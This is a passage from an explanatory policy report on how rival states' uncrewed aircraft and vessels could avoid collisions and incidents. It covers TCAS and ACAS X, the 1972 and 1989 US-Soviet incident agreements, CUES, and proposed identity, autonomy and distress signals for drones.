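In 2014 NASA flew an early version on Ikhana, its unarmed variant of the Predator B drone, in staged encounters with crewed aircraft. The flights showed that a large drone could carry out the avoidance manoeuvres automatically. Mathematical checks of the wider ACAS X family have been less reassuring. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues worked out conditions under which an advisory is provably safe, then checked an early version of the system for crewed aircraft against them. In some cases its advice didn't meet the conditions. The developers were still changing the software, so this is better evidence that such checks are useful than that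 the finished product is flawed.

For encounters between rivals, how the system models the other aircraft is a bigger concern. The published designs treat the other aircraft's changes of course largely as random, which is reasonable for an airliner whose pilot hasn't noticed the danger. But a fighter pilot who keeps turning towards a drone chooses each move in response to the drone's last one, and there is no reason to expect a system optimised against random movement to be good at escaping that pilot.

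### Standards for remotely piloted aircraft

ICAO uses the term "remotely piloted aircraft" for civil drones that a licensed pilot controls over a link. Until 26 November 2026, the 2024 edition of ICAO's Annex 2 requires these aircraft to have an airworthiness certificate under national regulations that are consistent with ICAO's standards. From that date, both the airworthiness certificate and the operator's certificate must meet the standards themselves.

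To get the special authorisation for a flight across another country, the operator normally has to apply at least seven days ahead. The application includes:

- the route, heights and speeds
- typical and maximum rates of climb, descent and turn
- the equipment for detecting and avoiding other aircraft
- what happens if the control link fails.

Over the high seas there is no state to ask for permission, but the operator must coordinate the flight with the air traffic authority for that area.

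Under these rules, a foreign navy would learn much of what it wants to know about an approaching drone. But they don't apply to military drones, and an air force would be reluctant to tell a rival a week in advance where its surveillance aircraft will be. They are also written for drones with a licensed remote pilot, so they don't suit a craft that chooses its own route for hours without contact well. CNAS recommends updating the multilateral air rules to cover uncrewed craft.

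### What would carry over to rivals

Secrecy about software is not a serious obstacle to this method. A rival that receives a TCAS message learns that a drone is about to climb, which it would see for itself a few seconds later, but nothing about the drone's rules of engagement.

The tie-break is also harder to exploit than the give-way rule at sea. An air force could give all its drones low addresses, so that when a drone and a foreign aircraft chose the same direction, the foreign aircraft would have to reverse. But the drone would still have to manoeuvre, and the foreign aircraft would lose only its choice of direction.

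The harder problem is getting military drones to transmit at all. TCAS gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder, and the operator of a drone on a secret mission has a strong reason to switch its transponder off, since anyone with a suitable receiver can pick up the signals. If the object that passed over the RAF tanker in February 2026 was a drone with no transponder, TCAS couldn't have warned the crew.

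Onboard radar can detect some silent aircraft, but it doesn't coordinate the manoeuvres needed to avoid them. Two drones that detect each other by radar but exchange no messages must each choose a manoeuvre from the geometry of the encounter alone. If the encounter is symmetrical, they may both climb, and they cannot break the tie by comparing addresses.

How much secrecy a drone loses by turning on a transponder depends on its mission. When Japanese fighters are flying beside a Chinese drone, Japan already knows its position, so the transponder would reveal little. On a strike mission, it could reveal the attack. A protocol that drones use only when both sides can already see them would still cover many peacetime encounters.

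TCAS also relies on unverified data from the other aircraft. Its advice depends on the altitude in the reply being accurate, and a hostile transmitter could send replies from an aircraft that doesn't exist. If a drone always followed its avoidance system, a rival could then make it climb or descend at will, which would be another form of behavioural hacking. The existing limits would prevent some of the damage, because TCAS doesn't advise a descent below 1,100 feet above the ground or give any resolution advisory below about 1,000 feet. Stronger protection would require the aircraft to authenticate each other's messages, and rivals would have to agree on a method.

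When a fighter intercepts an airliner to identify it, the airliner's avoidance system may treat the fighter as a collision threat and advise a sudden manoeuvre. ICAO warns that the fighter's pilot might mistake the manoeuvre for a sign of unfriendly intentions. ICAO therefore tells interceptors to stop transmitting their height within at least 20 nautical miles of the airliner. Without that information, the airliner's system can still display the fighter but won't advise a climb or descent.

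This precaution works because the interceptor knows how the other aircraft's equipment will react and adjusts its own signals to suit. A fighter crew approaching a foreign drone usually doesn't know how the drone's equipment will react. If the drone dives away, the crew can't tell whether it is avoiding a collision, fleeing or starting an attack. An air force could program its drones to hold their course during an interception, but then they couldn't automatically avoid a collision if the interceptor misjudged its approach.

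Collision avoidance advisories work when both parties want to avoid a collision, but no protocol can make a hostile pilot keep his distance. CNAS doubts that even an agreement on safe conduct would have prevented the 2023 Black Sea collision. A government may also be willing to lose a cheap drone that it sends towards an expensive one.

The number and size of drones are a further difficulty. The designers of TCAS planned for up to 24 aircraft within 5 nautical miles, and each unit can track about 30. A group of 100 drones in the same area would be about four times as dense. TCAS units transmit less when many others are nearby, to avoid interfering with ground radars, so fitting every drone with TCAS could shorten the range at which airliners detect each other. The smallest drones couldn't carry the equipment. RTCA has published a separate standard for small drones, ACAS sXu, which can use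 other sources of tracking data, including ground equipment, but rival forces are unlikely to share those sources.

The rules for formation flying suggest a partial remedy. In controlled airspace, a civil formation counts as a single aircraft for navigation and position reports if every member stays within 1 kilometre of the leader horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A group of drones could similarly carry one transponder, on the leader. At cruising heights, TCAS is designed to achieve at least 600 feet of vertical separation, so a drone 100 feet closer to the other aircraft than the leader would normally still have 500 feet. But the whole group would have to climb or descend together, and TCAS would not detect a drone that had drifted away from it.

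## What do military incident agreements do, and do they cover uncrewed craft?

Collision rules alone don't keep rival armed forces apart, because they follow each other's ships to gather intelligence and sometimes crowd them to make a point. In May 1968, a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes of the American aircraft carrier Essex in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed on another attempt, killing its crew. In the Sea of Japan, Soviet warships collided with an American destroyer trying to keep them away from a carrier's flight operations. Better rules about who gives way would not have prevented either accident, because the Soviet crews had come close on purpose.

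Rival states sign incident agreements to limit how their forces may behave while they watch and follow each other. The agreements are meant to fill gaps in the international rules. A ship can shadow a carrier for a week without breaking the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to American crews, acknowledges that these rules do not fully account for surveillance. It adds that no internationally recognised rules exist for aircraft approaching ships or for military aircraft approaching each other.

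### The 1972 agreement

The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this to their treating the matter as a practical one and keeping politics out of it. The US Navy secretary and the Soviet navy's commander signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

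The agreement requires both navies to follow the collision rules and adds duties for ships that deliberately operate close to each other. A ship on surveillance must stay far enough away to avoid a risk of collision, and must not hinder or endanger the ship it is watching. Ships must also stay clear of the other side's formations and of vessels that are launching aircraft. Neither side may aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other's craft, launch objects towards them or shine searchlights at a ship's bridge. Pilots may not practise attacks on the other side's ships or aircraft, or perform aerobatics over its ships.

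The ban on simulated attacks helps captains distinguish real threats from practice. Without it, a captain who sees another ship's gun turret swing towards him cannot tell whether its crew is practising, and his rules of engagement may allow him to fire if he thinks they are not. If both navies stop aiming at each other for practice, an aimed gun becomes a more reliable sign of an attack.

Crews use a code of short signals to tell each other what they are about to do, so they don't need a common language. "RT9-6" means that a ship will cross 600 metres behind the other, and "UY3-2" warns of gunnery practice to the east. The other crew answers "ZL1" if it has understood and "ZL3" if it hasn't. They can send the signals by flag, flashing light or radio. On the radio, they call each other "U.S. warship" and "Russian warship".

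The rest of the system deals with complaints. American crews must report a suspected violation promptly and send a detailed account within 15 working days. The Navy's instruction calls for a chronology, a reconstructed chart and preferably video, with part of the reporting ship in the foreground for perspective. The Navy may raise the matter with the Russian naval attaché within a short time, though under the instruction this is explicitly not a diplomatic protest. Both navies review the reports at a yearly meeting. They met in May 2021 after missing 2020 because of the pandemic, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

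An officer can therefore complain about a dangerous pass without his government having to take a public position on it. Eleven other NATO members later signed similar agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

### Territory, jamming and the Pacific

The 1972 agreement applies only beyond the territorial sea. In 1987 Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US officer, suggested a similar forum for incidents on land and in territorial waters. This led to the Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, which the two countries signed in June 1989. The registered text, the United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), covers four kinds of conduct near the other side's forces in peacetime:

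- entering the other country's territory by mistake or because of force majeure
- using lasers in a way that could injure people or damage equipment
- hampering the other side's forces dangerously in a "Special Caution Area", a region that both sides have agreed to designate
- interfering with command and control networks in a way that could injure people or damage equipment.

Under the last rule, forces that detect harmful interference may tell the other side's nearby forces that they think those forces are causing it. If those forces find that they are, they must quickly stop. A joint commission discusses compliance at a yearly meeting much like the naval review.

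Western Pacific navies adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) in Qingdao, China, in April 2014. gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts* describes a draft that Reuters had obtained, which an official said was close to the final version. The draft lists English terms for navies to use and specifies when to fire green, yellow and red flares. It describes the code as a "coordinated means of communication" and is not legally binding.

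In November 2014 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed a memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air, which draws on both the COLREGs and CUES. It lists actions commanders should avoid, such as shining lights at another vessel's bridge or pointing a laser at its personnel. A supplement of September 2015 covers encounters between aircraft. It includes a request that aircrew not use rude language or unfriendly gestures, which presupposes a crew on board.

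### Did the agreements reduce incidents?

Two years after the 1972 agreement took effect, the number of incidents had fallen from 100 a year to 40, according to Pedrozo's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012). Pedrozo, a retired US Navy lawyer, takes the figure from an article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral. CNAS cites the best-known study of the agreement, Sean Lynn-Jones's *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), to support the conclusion that collisions and near-collisions became fewer and less severe but did not stop.

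A fall in incidents after 1972 could have had causes other than the agreement. Relations were already improving, and President Nixon was in Moscow for a summit when the two navies signed. The US fleet also shrank from more than 900 ships in 1968 to fewer than 600 by the mid-1970s, which would have reduced the opportunities for incidents, although the Soviet navy was sending more ships to sea. Separating these effects would require knowing how many encounters there were as well as how many went wrong. Governments ready to sign such an agreement may also have already told their captains to avoid incidents.

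Better relations can't be the whole explanation. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean in support of opposing sides, and Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them. In 1985, after several years of renewed hostility, Navy Secretary John Lehman said incidents were "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s", according to a Federation of American Scientists summary of the agreement. Lehman ran one of the two navies and gave no numbers, so the 1973 case is better evidence. But even in 1973, the captains had a strong reason to be careful apart from the agreement, because a mistake could have started a nuclear war.

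On 12 February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped the American cruiser Yorktown and destroyer Caron in the Black Sea. The American ships were within 12 nautical miles of the Crimean coast, asserting a right of innocent passage that Moscow disputed. The 1972 agreement doesn't apply in the territorial sea, so the bumping is better evidence of the agreement's limited reach than of Soviet bad faith. CNAS, however, treats it as an example of a state breaking an agreement once it becomes inconvenient. In September 1989 the two governments settled the dispute over innocent passage with a joint statement.

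The record between the United States and China is worse. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer Decatur in the South China Sea. In June 2023 another Chinese warship cut across the bow of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait, at about 150 yards. That October the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous ten. All of this happened under the memorandum. It clearly did not have the effect that many people credit to the 1972 agreement, though there might have been even more dangerous encounters without it.

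Pedrozo predicted in 2012 that a US-Chinese version of the Soviet agreement would fail. Some of his reasons are now outdated, such as his claim that China's navy was too weak to be treated as an equal. China has since put three aircraft carriers into service. His legal argument has held up better. Washington and Moscow both wanted their navies to be free to operate anywhere, so they only had to agree on how ships should behave when they met. Beijing objects to American surveillance ships and aircraft being in its economic zone at all, so a rule about safe distances can't satisfy it.

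Shugart argues that Chinese officials deliberately make encounters seem dangerous to discourage American operations near China. If he is right, Beijing benefits from scares that an American admiral would count as failures of the memorandum. Such an agreement depends on both sides fearing an accident more than they value the threat of one. That balance could change as China sends more ships and drones into the open Pacific, where foreign forces can harass them in turn.

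Pedrozo also pointed out that navies often did not do the harassing themselves. In March 2009 a Chinese navy intelligence ship, two vessels from civilian agencies and two cargo ships surrounded the Impeccable, an unarmed American surveillance ship. The cargo ships tried to snag the sonar cable it was towing, then stopped in its path, forcing it to make an emergency stop. An agreement between navies would have bound only the intelligence ship.

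### Is a craft without a crew a ship or an aircraft?

The 1972 agreement defines an aircraft as a "manned" military craft, which excludes all drones, including the American MQ-9 that came down in the Black Sea in 2023. The United States does invoke the agreement when there are people aboard. For example, a US statement carried by Seapower named the agreement after a Russian Su-27 fighter passed so close to an American EP-3 surveillance plane that the crew felt turbulence.

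It is less clear whether the agreement covers uncrewed vessels. Its definition of a warship, like the one in the Law of the Sea Convention, requires a crew under naval discipline, so the same dispute arises over whether a crew ashore counts. The agreement also covers naval auxiliaries, such as supply and survey ships, without requiring a crew, so a navy might bring an uncrewed vessel under the agreement by classifying it as an auxiliary. The other state could object to that classification, most likely just after a collision with the vessel.

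Shugart similarly concludes that the definitions in the 2014 US-Chinese memorandum and CUES appear to exclude uncrewed warships. CNAS notes that CUES does mention uncrewed aircraft but would need updating to cover fully autonomous ones. Shugart finds the 2015 supplement to the memorandum ambiguous about how an uncrewed aircraft should avoid a collision, and says it offers little guidance for when two uncrewed aircraft meet.

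The 1989 agreement is much easier to apply to uncrewed craft, probably by accident. It protects "equipment" as well as personnel, and defines equipment to include any military aircraft except spacecraft, with no mention of a crew.

| Agreement | Uncrewed aircraft | Uncrewed surface vessels |
|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet, 1972 | Excluded | Disputable |
| US-Soviet, 1989 | Covered as equipment | Covered if they count as warships or auxiliaries |
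| CUES, 2014 | Mentioned, according to CNAS | Apparently excluded as warships, according to Shugart |
| US-Chinese, 2014 and 2015 | Ambiguous, according to Shugart | Apparently excluded as warships, according to Shugart |

None of these agreements would have helped Deeks's two fleets. According to the US Navy's instruction, the 1972 agreement covers submarines only when they are on the surface, and the 1989 agreement sets the same limit for naval forces.

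### Protecting people but not sensors

Shugart finds no instruction to commanders in the 2014 memorandum to avoid blinding an uncrewed vessel's sensors, interfering with its systems or jamming its communications. A laser aimed at the vessel's cameras or a jammer tuned to its control link would disrupt its operation much as a searchlight on a ship's bridge at night dazzles the officers who are steering. He reports that the memorandum does rule out boarding or salvaging the other side's military vessels without consent. When China took the American glider off the Philippines in 2016, it described the glider as an unidentified device, which would have put it outside that protection too.

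The American agreements with Moscow cover more of these acts. The European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016) reports that the US-Russian naval agreement has no ban on harmful lasers. But the US Navy's instruction lists one, as well as a ban on deliberately interfering with communication systems. The instruction follows the text as the two governments amended it in 1998, which may explain the difference. The gap in the US-Russian agreements is therefore mainly in their definitions. If drones counted as aircraft, jamming their control links would already be forbidden.

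The 1989 agreement may forbid jamming a drone's control link. Suppose a Russian ship jams the link to an American surveillance drone over the Baltic, and the drone crashes. The agreement defines interference as hampering the signals that provide for "the control of personnel and equipment", which describes the link well, and the crash is damage to equipment. The complaint procedure is harder to apply, because it is for personnel "in proximity" to the other side's forces, and the drone's operator may be in Nevada. The operator also may not know whether a jammer or a fault cut the link.

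The rules on straying across a border have a similar weakness. Personnel who realise that they have entered the other country, or may be about to, must keep trying to make contact, take account of any instructions, and either leave or go to a place the other side designates. There, the other side must help repair their equipment. A remote operator who can still steer the drone could do all of this by radio or telephone. If the link has failed and the drone is flying its stored route, the operator could warn the other side, but nobody could redirect the drone. The agreement also covers only entries caused by force majeure or by unintentional actions of personnel, so lawyers would have to decide which of these describes an error in navigation software.

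### Who answers the radio?

All of these arrangements depend on someone replying. The 1989 agreement requires aircrews to monitor an emergency frequency whenever the two sides' aircraft come into visual contact. Shugart warns that uncrewed craft may not be equipped to use the standard frequencies. A large drone can carry a radio that relays voices to its operator, but a small one may have no room for one, and an autonomous craft may have no operator in contact.

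The signal code for American and Russian ships would be easier for software to handle than ordinary speech, because each signal has one fixed meaning. But it has no signal for a vessel that has nobody aboard or has lost its link. The nearest are "PJ3", which reports a steering failure, and "NB1", which a survey ship can use to point out equipment it has put in the water and is not towing. A ship that had just released a glider could use "NB1" to claim it, if the ship stayed close enough to signal.

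Unanswered calls also affect the yearly reviews. A navy can bring its drone's video and position data, which may be better evidence than a sailor's photographs. But the instruction also calls for information on which signals the crews exchanged and whether both acknowledged them. If the drone received a warning and its software did not respond, the navy would have to explain what the software was designed to do, and it would probably not want to discuss that with its rival.

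The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol of amendments to the Agreement* (2021), which Britain and Russia signed in Moscow on 27 May 2021, revises their 1986 naval agreement. It deletes the word "manned" from the second paragraph of Article 1, where the American agreement defines aircraft. It also forbids ships to jam the other side's communication systems and aircraft to jam its "systems" in general, which could include radar. The protocol was not yet in force when the British government presented it to Parliament that June, eight months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Still, it is evidence that two rivals could agree to extend an existing agreement to drones by deleting one word.

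The protocol makes no such change to the paragraph on ships, but it adds a requirement that ships make radio contact when they come within 2 nautical miles of each other by day, or 3 at night or in poor visibility. Two vessels approaching head-on at 12 knots each would cover the last 2 miles in five minutes. If one of them were uncrewed, its navy would need someone ashore who could take the call within that time, or software that could answer automatically.

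## What signals could uncrewed craft give each other?

An uncrewed vessel can show a light or send an automatic broadcast, as ships and aircraft have long done to identify themselves, announce a turn or report that they can't steer. A signal between rivals has to meet stricter requirements. The other side must be able to perceive it, outsiders shouldn't be able to forge or jam it, and it shouldn't reveal a position that the sender has good reason to hide. The sender also shouldn't gain by lying, or the other side will learn to ignore the signal.

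### Identity

At night, a ship with an engine shows a white light on its mast, a red one on its left side, a green one on its right and a white one at the back. Another crew can use these lights to work out roughly which way the ship is heading. They can tell its nationality only from its flag or hull markings, which they have to see in daylight and from fairly close.

Radio broadcasts carry farther. With AIS, a ship transmits a nine-digit identity number and its position, course and speed every few seconds. The aviation equivalent is ADS-B, in which an aircraft finds its position by satellite navigation and its transponder broadcasts it about twice a second. Many countries also require small civil drones to use remote identification, a short-range broadcast by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth.

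| Signal | Who can perceive it | Forgery and jamming | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights and flags | Anyone within a few miles in clear weather | Easy to fake, hard to jam | Position, at short range |
| AIS | Ships within roughly 20 miles, and satellites | Easy to fake and jam | Position and identity, worldwide |
| ADS-B | Receivers more than 100 miles away, and satellites | Easy to fake and jam | Position and identity, worldwide |
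| Remote identification | Phones within about a kilometre | Easy to fake and jam | The drone's position and usually its operator's |

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, points out that drone identification broadcasts are unencrypted, so anyone can substitute false data in them. AIS has the same weakness. In June 2021 AIS tracks showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both ships moored in Odesa.

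A navy with radar can detect a false position, so a CNAS study counts AIS and ADS-B broadcasts among the things rivals can verify. A false identity is much harder to detect. The study lists a craft's ownership among the things outsiders can't readily check, because manufacturers sell the same model to several countries. A surveillance vessel might get much closer to a naval exercise by broadcasting a research institute's identification number.

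A digital signature would make that lie much harder. Each navy would keep a secret key and publish a matching public one. Its craft would sign each message with the secret key, and anyone with the public key could check the signature but not produce one. Each message would have to include the time and position, or an impostor could record it and send it again later. Military aircraft already identify friends by coded replies, but those systems use shared secret keys, which rivals can't exchange. Signatures would also make messages longer, since a common type is 512 bits, about three times as much data as an ordinary AIS position report.

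*Instant Friend-or-Foe Identification for Stealth Devices in Coalition-Drone Swarms* (Lassfolk and Kari, 2025) proposes a secure way for allied craft that have never met to identify each other while staying hidden. Rivals need less, because they only have to know whose craft they have met and don't have to trust it. But no signature can force an owner to identify its craft.

Lights and radio are of little use under water. In 2017 NATO adopted JANUS, an open standard that lets underwater devices from different makers contact each other with short digital messages sent by sound. Deeks's two fleets could have used something like it before anyone turned on sonar, but a vehicle that answered would have given away its position, which its owner usually wants to hide.

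### Friendly fire in Ukraine

Ukraine's armed forces have had trouble identifying even their own drones. Units used to coordinate flights in chat groups, and their own side's jammers, air defences and interceptors accounted for up to half of all downed drones, according to Odessa Journal's *‘Aerorozvidka’ and Cossack Labs unveil UA droneID to identify friend-or-foe*. UA droneID, launched in 2023, shows friendly drones on Delta, the army's digital battle map. Aerorozvidka, one of UA droneID's two developers, says friendly-fire cases then fell by about 90 percent.

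That figure probably doesn't describe the whole front. In May 2026 a manager at the drone maker Frontline Robotics still called friendly fire and friendly jamming one of the main causes of equipment losses, as Polsat News' *Ukraińscy żołnierze niszczą własną broń. Robią to w jednym celu* (2026) reports. The system can protect only the drones that carry it, and just over 15 manufacturers had joined when Aerorozvidka made its claim. The same manager thought it might be better to shoot down anything drone-like that comes within 100 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in under four seconds, which is too little time to check a map.

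Crews also make the opposite mistake. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a radio specialist cited in 112.ua's *Why Ukraine's Anti-Drone Systems Sometimes Target Their Own UAVs*, says that interceptor pilots often hesitate over an unfamiliar aircraft because it might be a Ukrainian intelligence drone costing up to $300,000 or a Russian drone on its way home.

Jamming makes identification even harder. In Sandboxx's *Ukraine's electronic warfare fight against Russian drones is so chaotic*, a drone operator explains that Russia's Zala and Ukraine's Shark reconnaissance drones share frequencies, so Ukrainians who jam one also jam the other. The jamming would also block any identification signal sent on those frequencies.

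A drone that identifies itself is easier to find. Aerorozvidka's head, Yaroslav Honchar, acknowledges in Militarnyi's *Russia begins testing IFF system for drones* that a friend-or-foe system can affect a drone's visibility. The problem is greatest for drones that depend on radio silence, such as fibre-optic ones, because an identification transmitter would again give the enemy a signal to look for. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70 percent of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

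Even within one army, some people gain by lying about whose drone was shot down. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies* relays a report that Russian soldiers pass off wreckage of their own side's drones as Ukrainian to collect rewards. Ukraine's government runs the outlet and has its own reasons to repeat the story.

### Who or what is in control

A captain who meets an uncrewed vessel may want to know whether a person is steering it, since a person can answer a call and reconsider. In their CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre suggest that armed forces could use paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast to show how autonomous their craft are. Paint would be a poor choice for a craft whose level of autonomy changes during a mission. Lights could change with it, as they do on some cars. California and Nevada have let Mercedes-Benz fit turquoise lamps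 that light up while software is driving.

Such a marking is easy to fake, because any craft can carry a lamp that means "autonomous". Horowitz and Scharre compare it with a fighter pilot tipping a wing to show the missiles underneath, which the pilot can't do without having missiles.

A navy could gain by lying about whether a person controls its vessels. It might pass off a remotely operated vessel as autonomous, because a rival who believes that nobody can change the vessel's course is more likely to get out of its way. The navy could then also blame the software for whatever went wrong. Another navy might claim that a person is supervising an autonomous vessel, to discourage rivals from probing its programming.

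Suppose half of a navy's craft are autonomous and all of these show the lamp. If a share q of its remotely operated craft show it too, then

chance that a craft with the lamp is autonomous = 1 / (1 + q)

Suppose every autonomous craft shows a lamp to signal that it is autonomous, and an observer who couldn't see the lamp would put the chance that a craft is autonomous at 50 percent. If no remotely operated craft shows the lamp falsely, a craft with a lamp is certain to be autonomous. If half of the remotely operated craft show it falsely, the chance falls to 67 percent, and if they all do, it is back to 50 percent. A rival can't measure how many remotely operated craft lie, so he doesn't know how far to trust the lamp.

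Even an honest marking may mislead. Leys describes a common scale from Human Rights Watch with three levels: people choose the targets, the machine chooses them but a supervisor can override it, or the machine chooses them and nobody can override it. The scale is about weapons, so it is unclear how it applies to a vessel that steers itself for weeks but needs a person's approval to fire. A foreign captain who took the vessel's marking lamp to mean that it could also fire by itself might treat it as a much greater threat than it is. The label "supervised" is also unclear, because the supervisor might be watching live video or checking in once an hour.

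Horowitz and Scharre note that operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated systems badly enough to cause accidents, and an outside observer knows far less. They warn that a signal that people trust but misread could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

Navies could avoid much of this by making claims that others can check. Shugart's recommendations for CNAS include providing working frequencies on which crewed ships and aircraft can reach uncrewed ones. If a navy announced that someone would answer within a minute, any passing ship could call and time the reply. The ship's captain mainly wants to know whether a request to slow down will have any effect, and can watch for that. The call wouldn't establish whether a person or software was steering, since software can hold a conversation too.

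### The next manoeuvre

Ships announce turns by whistle. At sea, one short blast means the ship is turning right, two mean it is turning left, and three mean its engines are running astern. In American inland waters, one blast is instead a proposal to pass left side to left side, and the other ship has to reply. Software on a vessel must therefore interpret one blast differently when the vessel enters an American harbour. The whistle on a ship the length of the Seahawk only has to be audible a mile away.

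Civil drone operators can give much longer notice of a manoeuvre than TCAS does. Under a 2021 standard from ASTM International, an American standards body, their computers share planned flights as blocks of airspace with start and end times, and can detect an overlap before take-off. NASA's *UAS Traffic Management Conflict Management Model* treats leaving such a block and losing control as separate abnormal conditions. Ships can exchange routes in a comparable format, S-421. These standards are for civil traffic, whose operators want to avoid each other.

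Rival navies' uncrewed vessels could broadcast short-term limits on their own movements. A vessel might announce that for the next ten minutes it will stay within 200 metres of a given line and below 10 knots. A nearby ship could check this by radar without knowing anything about the vessel's software. If the vessel stayed within its announced limits 300 times in a row, and conditions stayed the same, an observer could be 95 percent confident that it would exceed them less than 1 percent of the time.

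A navy's good record might not last, because a navy that planned an attack would have every reason to build one up first. Publishing a craft's path also helps a rival block it, so ten minutes' notice is safer than a day's. General rules of behaviour are less sensitive. Shugart told Breaking Defense that the United States would reveal little by publishing its own, since it would probably program its craft to follow them anyway.

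### Loss of control

A vessel that can't manoeuvre as the COLREGs require is "not under command". *Rule 27* requires it to show two red lights, one above the other, or two black balls by day, and other ships keep clear of it. AIS has a code for the same condition. Vessels under 12 metres, including the 25-foot Saildrones, don't have to show the lights or balls. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 705 (M) remotely operated unmanned vessels (ROUVs)*, a British guidance note, recommends that operators of some very small uncrewed boats consider alternative arrangements.

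In American airspace, an uncrewed aircraft that loses its control link sets its transponder to code 7400 if it can, or otherwise to 7600, the general code for radio failure. Controllers see the code on their screens and can look up the route the operator planned for a lost link. A foreign warship might also receive the code, but it wouldn't have the route.

Shugart proposes a further signal to show that a craft has "gone rogue" and is no longer under its owner's effective control. None of the existing signals quite covers this. A drone transmitting 7400 may still be flying as planned, and an autonomous vessel that is meant to spend weeks out of contact hasn't failed when it does so. A rogue craft may still steer properly but go somewhere its owner doesn't want, and its software may not detect that anything is wrong.

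Engineers can fit a separate watchdog circuit that turns on the red lights if the main computer stops responding. The Australian Department of Defence's *Australian Naval Classification Rules* (2024) similarly call for large uncrewed vessels to have at least two independent ways of sending distress alerts to shore. But if the computer is running normally and making bad decisions, only the owner can raise the alarm, and only after noticing the problem.

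A navy could use a false signal to excuse a deliberate act. It might send a surveillance vessel into a rival's territorial sea with two red lights showing, photograph a submarine base and then blame a jammed rudder. It could plead force majeure, and it would hold the data that would disprove its story. A navy may also prefer not to signal a real failure, because a rival would learn that the craft can't get away.

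Both temptations would be weaker if the signal had consequences. Two navies could agree that a craft showing it must not use its engines, and that the other side may tow it clear but must then return it intact. Sending the signal falsely would then end the craft's mission immediately. An honest owner would get the craft back, but would have to trust the other side's promise to return it intact, and Iran reportedly kept the cameras when it returned two Saildrones.

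### A drifting vessel

Suppose state B's 20-metre uncrewed vessel loses its link at night and stops its engine, as programmed. Wind and current carry it at 2 knots towards a survey ship from state A's navy. The ship has an underwater vehicle out on a cable and can't move until it has hauled the vehicle in, which takes 40 minutes.

| Time to contact | Distance | No signal | Authenticated signal |
|---|---|---|---|
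| 60 minutes | 2 nautical miles | The captain calls by radio and gets no answer | He receives a signed message with the vessel's owner, position, condition and a contact frequency |
| 40 minutes | 1.3 nautical miles | He is still calling, and passes the last moment to haul in the cable and leave | He has spoken to B's duty officer and is already hauling in |
| 8 minutes | 500 metres | He opens fire | His ship has left |

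Without a signal, State A's captain can't tell whether State B's uncrewed vessel is drifting or creeping up on him. He also can't assume that it is harmless, since almost half of the uncrewed maritime systems covered in *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (2025), a study by the UN research institute UNIDIR, can carry weapons. State B knows only that its vessel stopped reporting and that State A then destroyed it in international waters.

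The signature proves only that the message came from B's navy, not that the vessel has lost control or is unarmed. The captain can compare the vessel's track with the wind and current, and if it turns or speeds up, he will know that the message is false. He doesn't have to believe B completely, because leaving early is the right choice either way. The message gives him a reason to leave in time and someone to call before he shoots.

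Without a signature, anyone could send the same message from a boat full of explosives. But if A's own jamming cut the vessel's link, it may also block the signed distress call. Two red lights would still be visible for about 2 miles on a clear night. The lights are hard to jam but easy to forge, so B's vessel should have both lights and signed messages, with a battery that doesn't depend on the engine.

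### Warnings to keep away

*Rule 27* also requires a vessel clearing mines to show three green lights or three balls to warn others that it is dangerous to come within 1,000 metres.

Warships usually warn others off by radio, which fails if the two sides use different frequencies. Before the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, it sent seven of its ten warnings on a military frequency that the airliner couldn't receive. An uncrewed craft would need the right receiver and either software or an operator able to understand the call.

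A warning is believable if the sender can carry it out and would want to. Horowitz and Scharre suggest in their CNAS paper that a state could announce that its autonomous ships will fire back if fired upon. They don't think anyone would believe a state that claimed its machines would start a war no leader could stop.

The easiest way to deceive with a signal is to claim more room than a craft needs. A drone that claims a 1,000-metre danger zone around itself closes a strip of sea 2 kilometres wide, so about 20 of them in a line could span the Strait of Hormuz at its narrowest point. Other crews couldn't just ignore the signal, since American underwater drones cleared mines there in 2026. But vessels hunting for mines usually work back and forth along parallel lines, so a captain would have good reason to doubt the three green lights that signal mine clearance if they stayed in one place all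 night.

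## What could states agree on, and what stands in the way?

Three green lights work as a warning because governments agreed long ago on what they mean. Rival states have agreed on very few other signals for uncrewed craft, and on very little about what these craft may do when another state's craft approaches. Researchers have proposed several ways to fill this gap. Most avoid a binding treaty because, according to Lawfare, governments have become reluctant to join treaties, and in the United States a non-binding measure doesn't need approval from Congress.

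### An incidents agreement for autonomous craft

In a 2021 CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement", based partly on the US-Soviet naval agreement of 1972. It would set rules for how craft behave when they meet. It could also require notice before autonomous craft enter disputed areas, and give armed forces a way to consult each other, perhaps over a hotline. The agreement wouldn't have to be legally binding, but states would probably need to write it down so that everyone knew what to expect.

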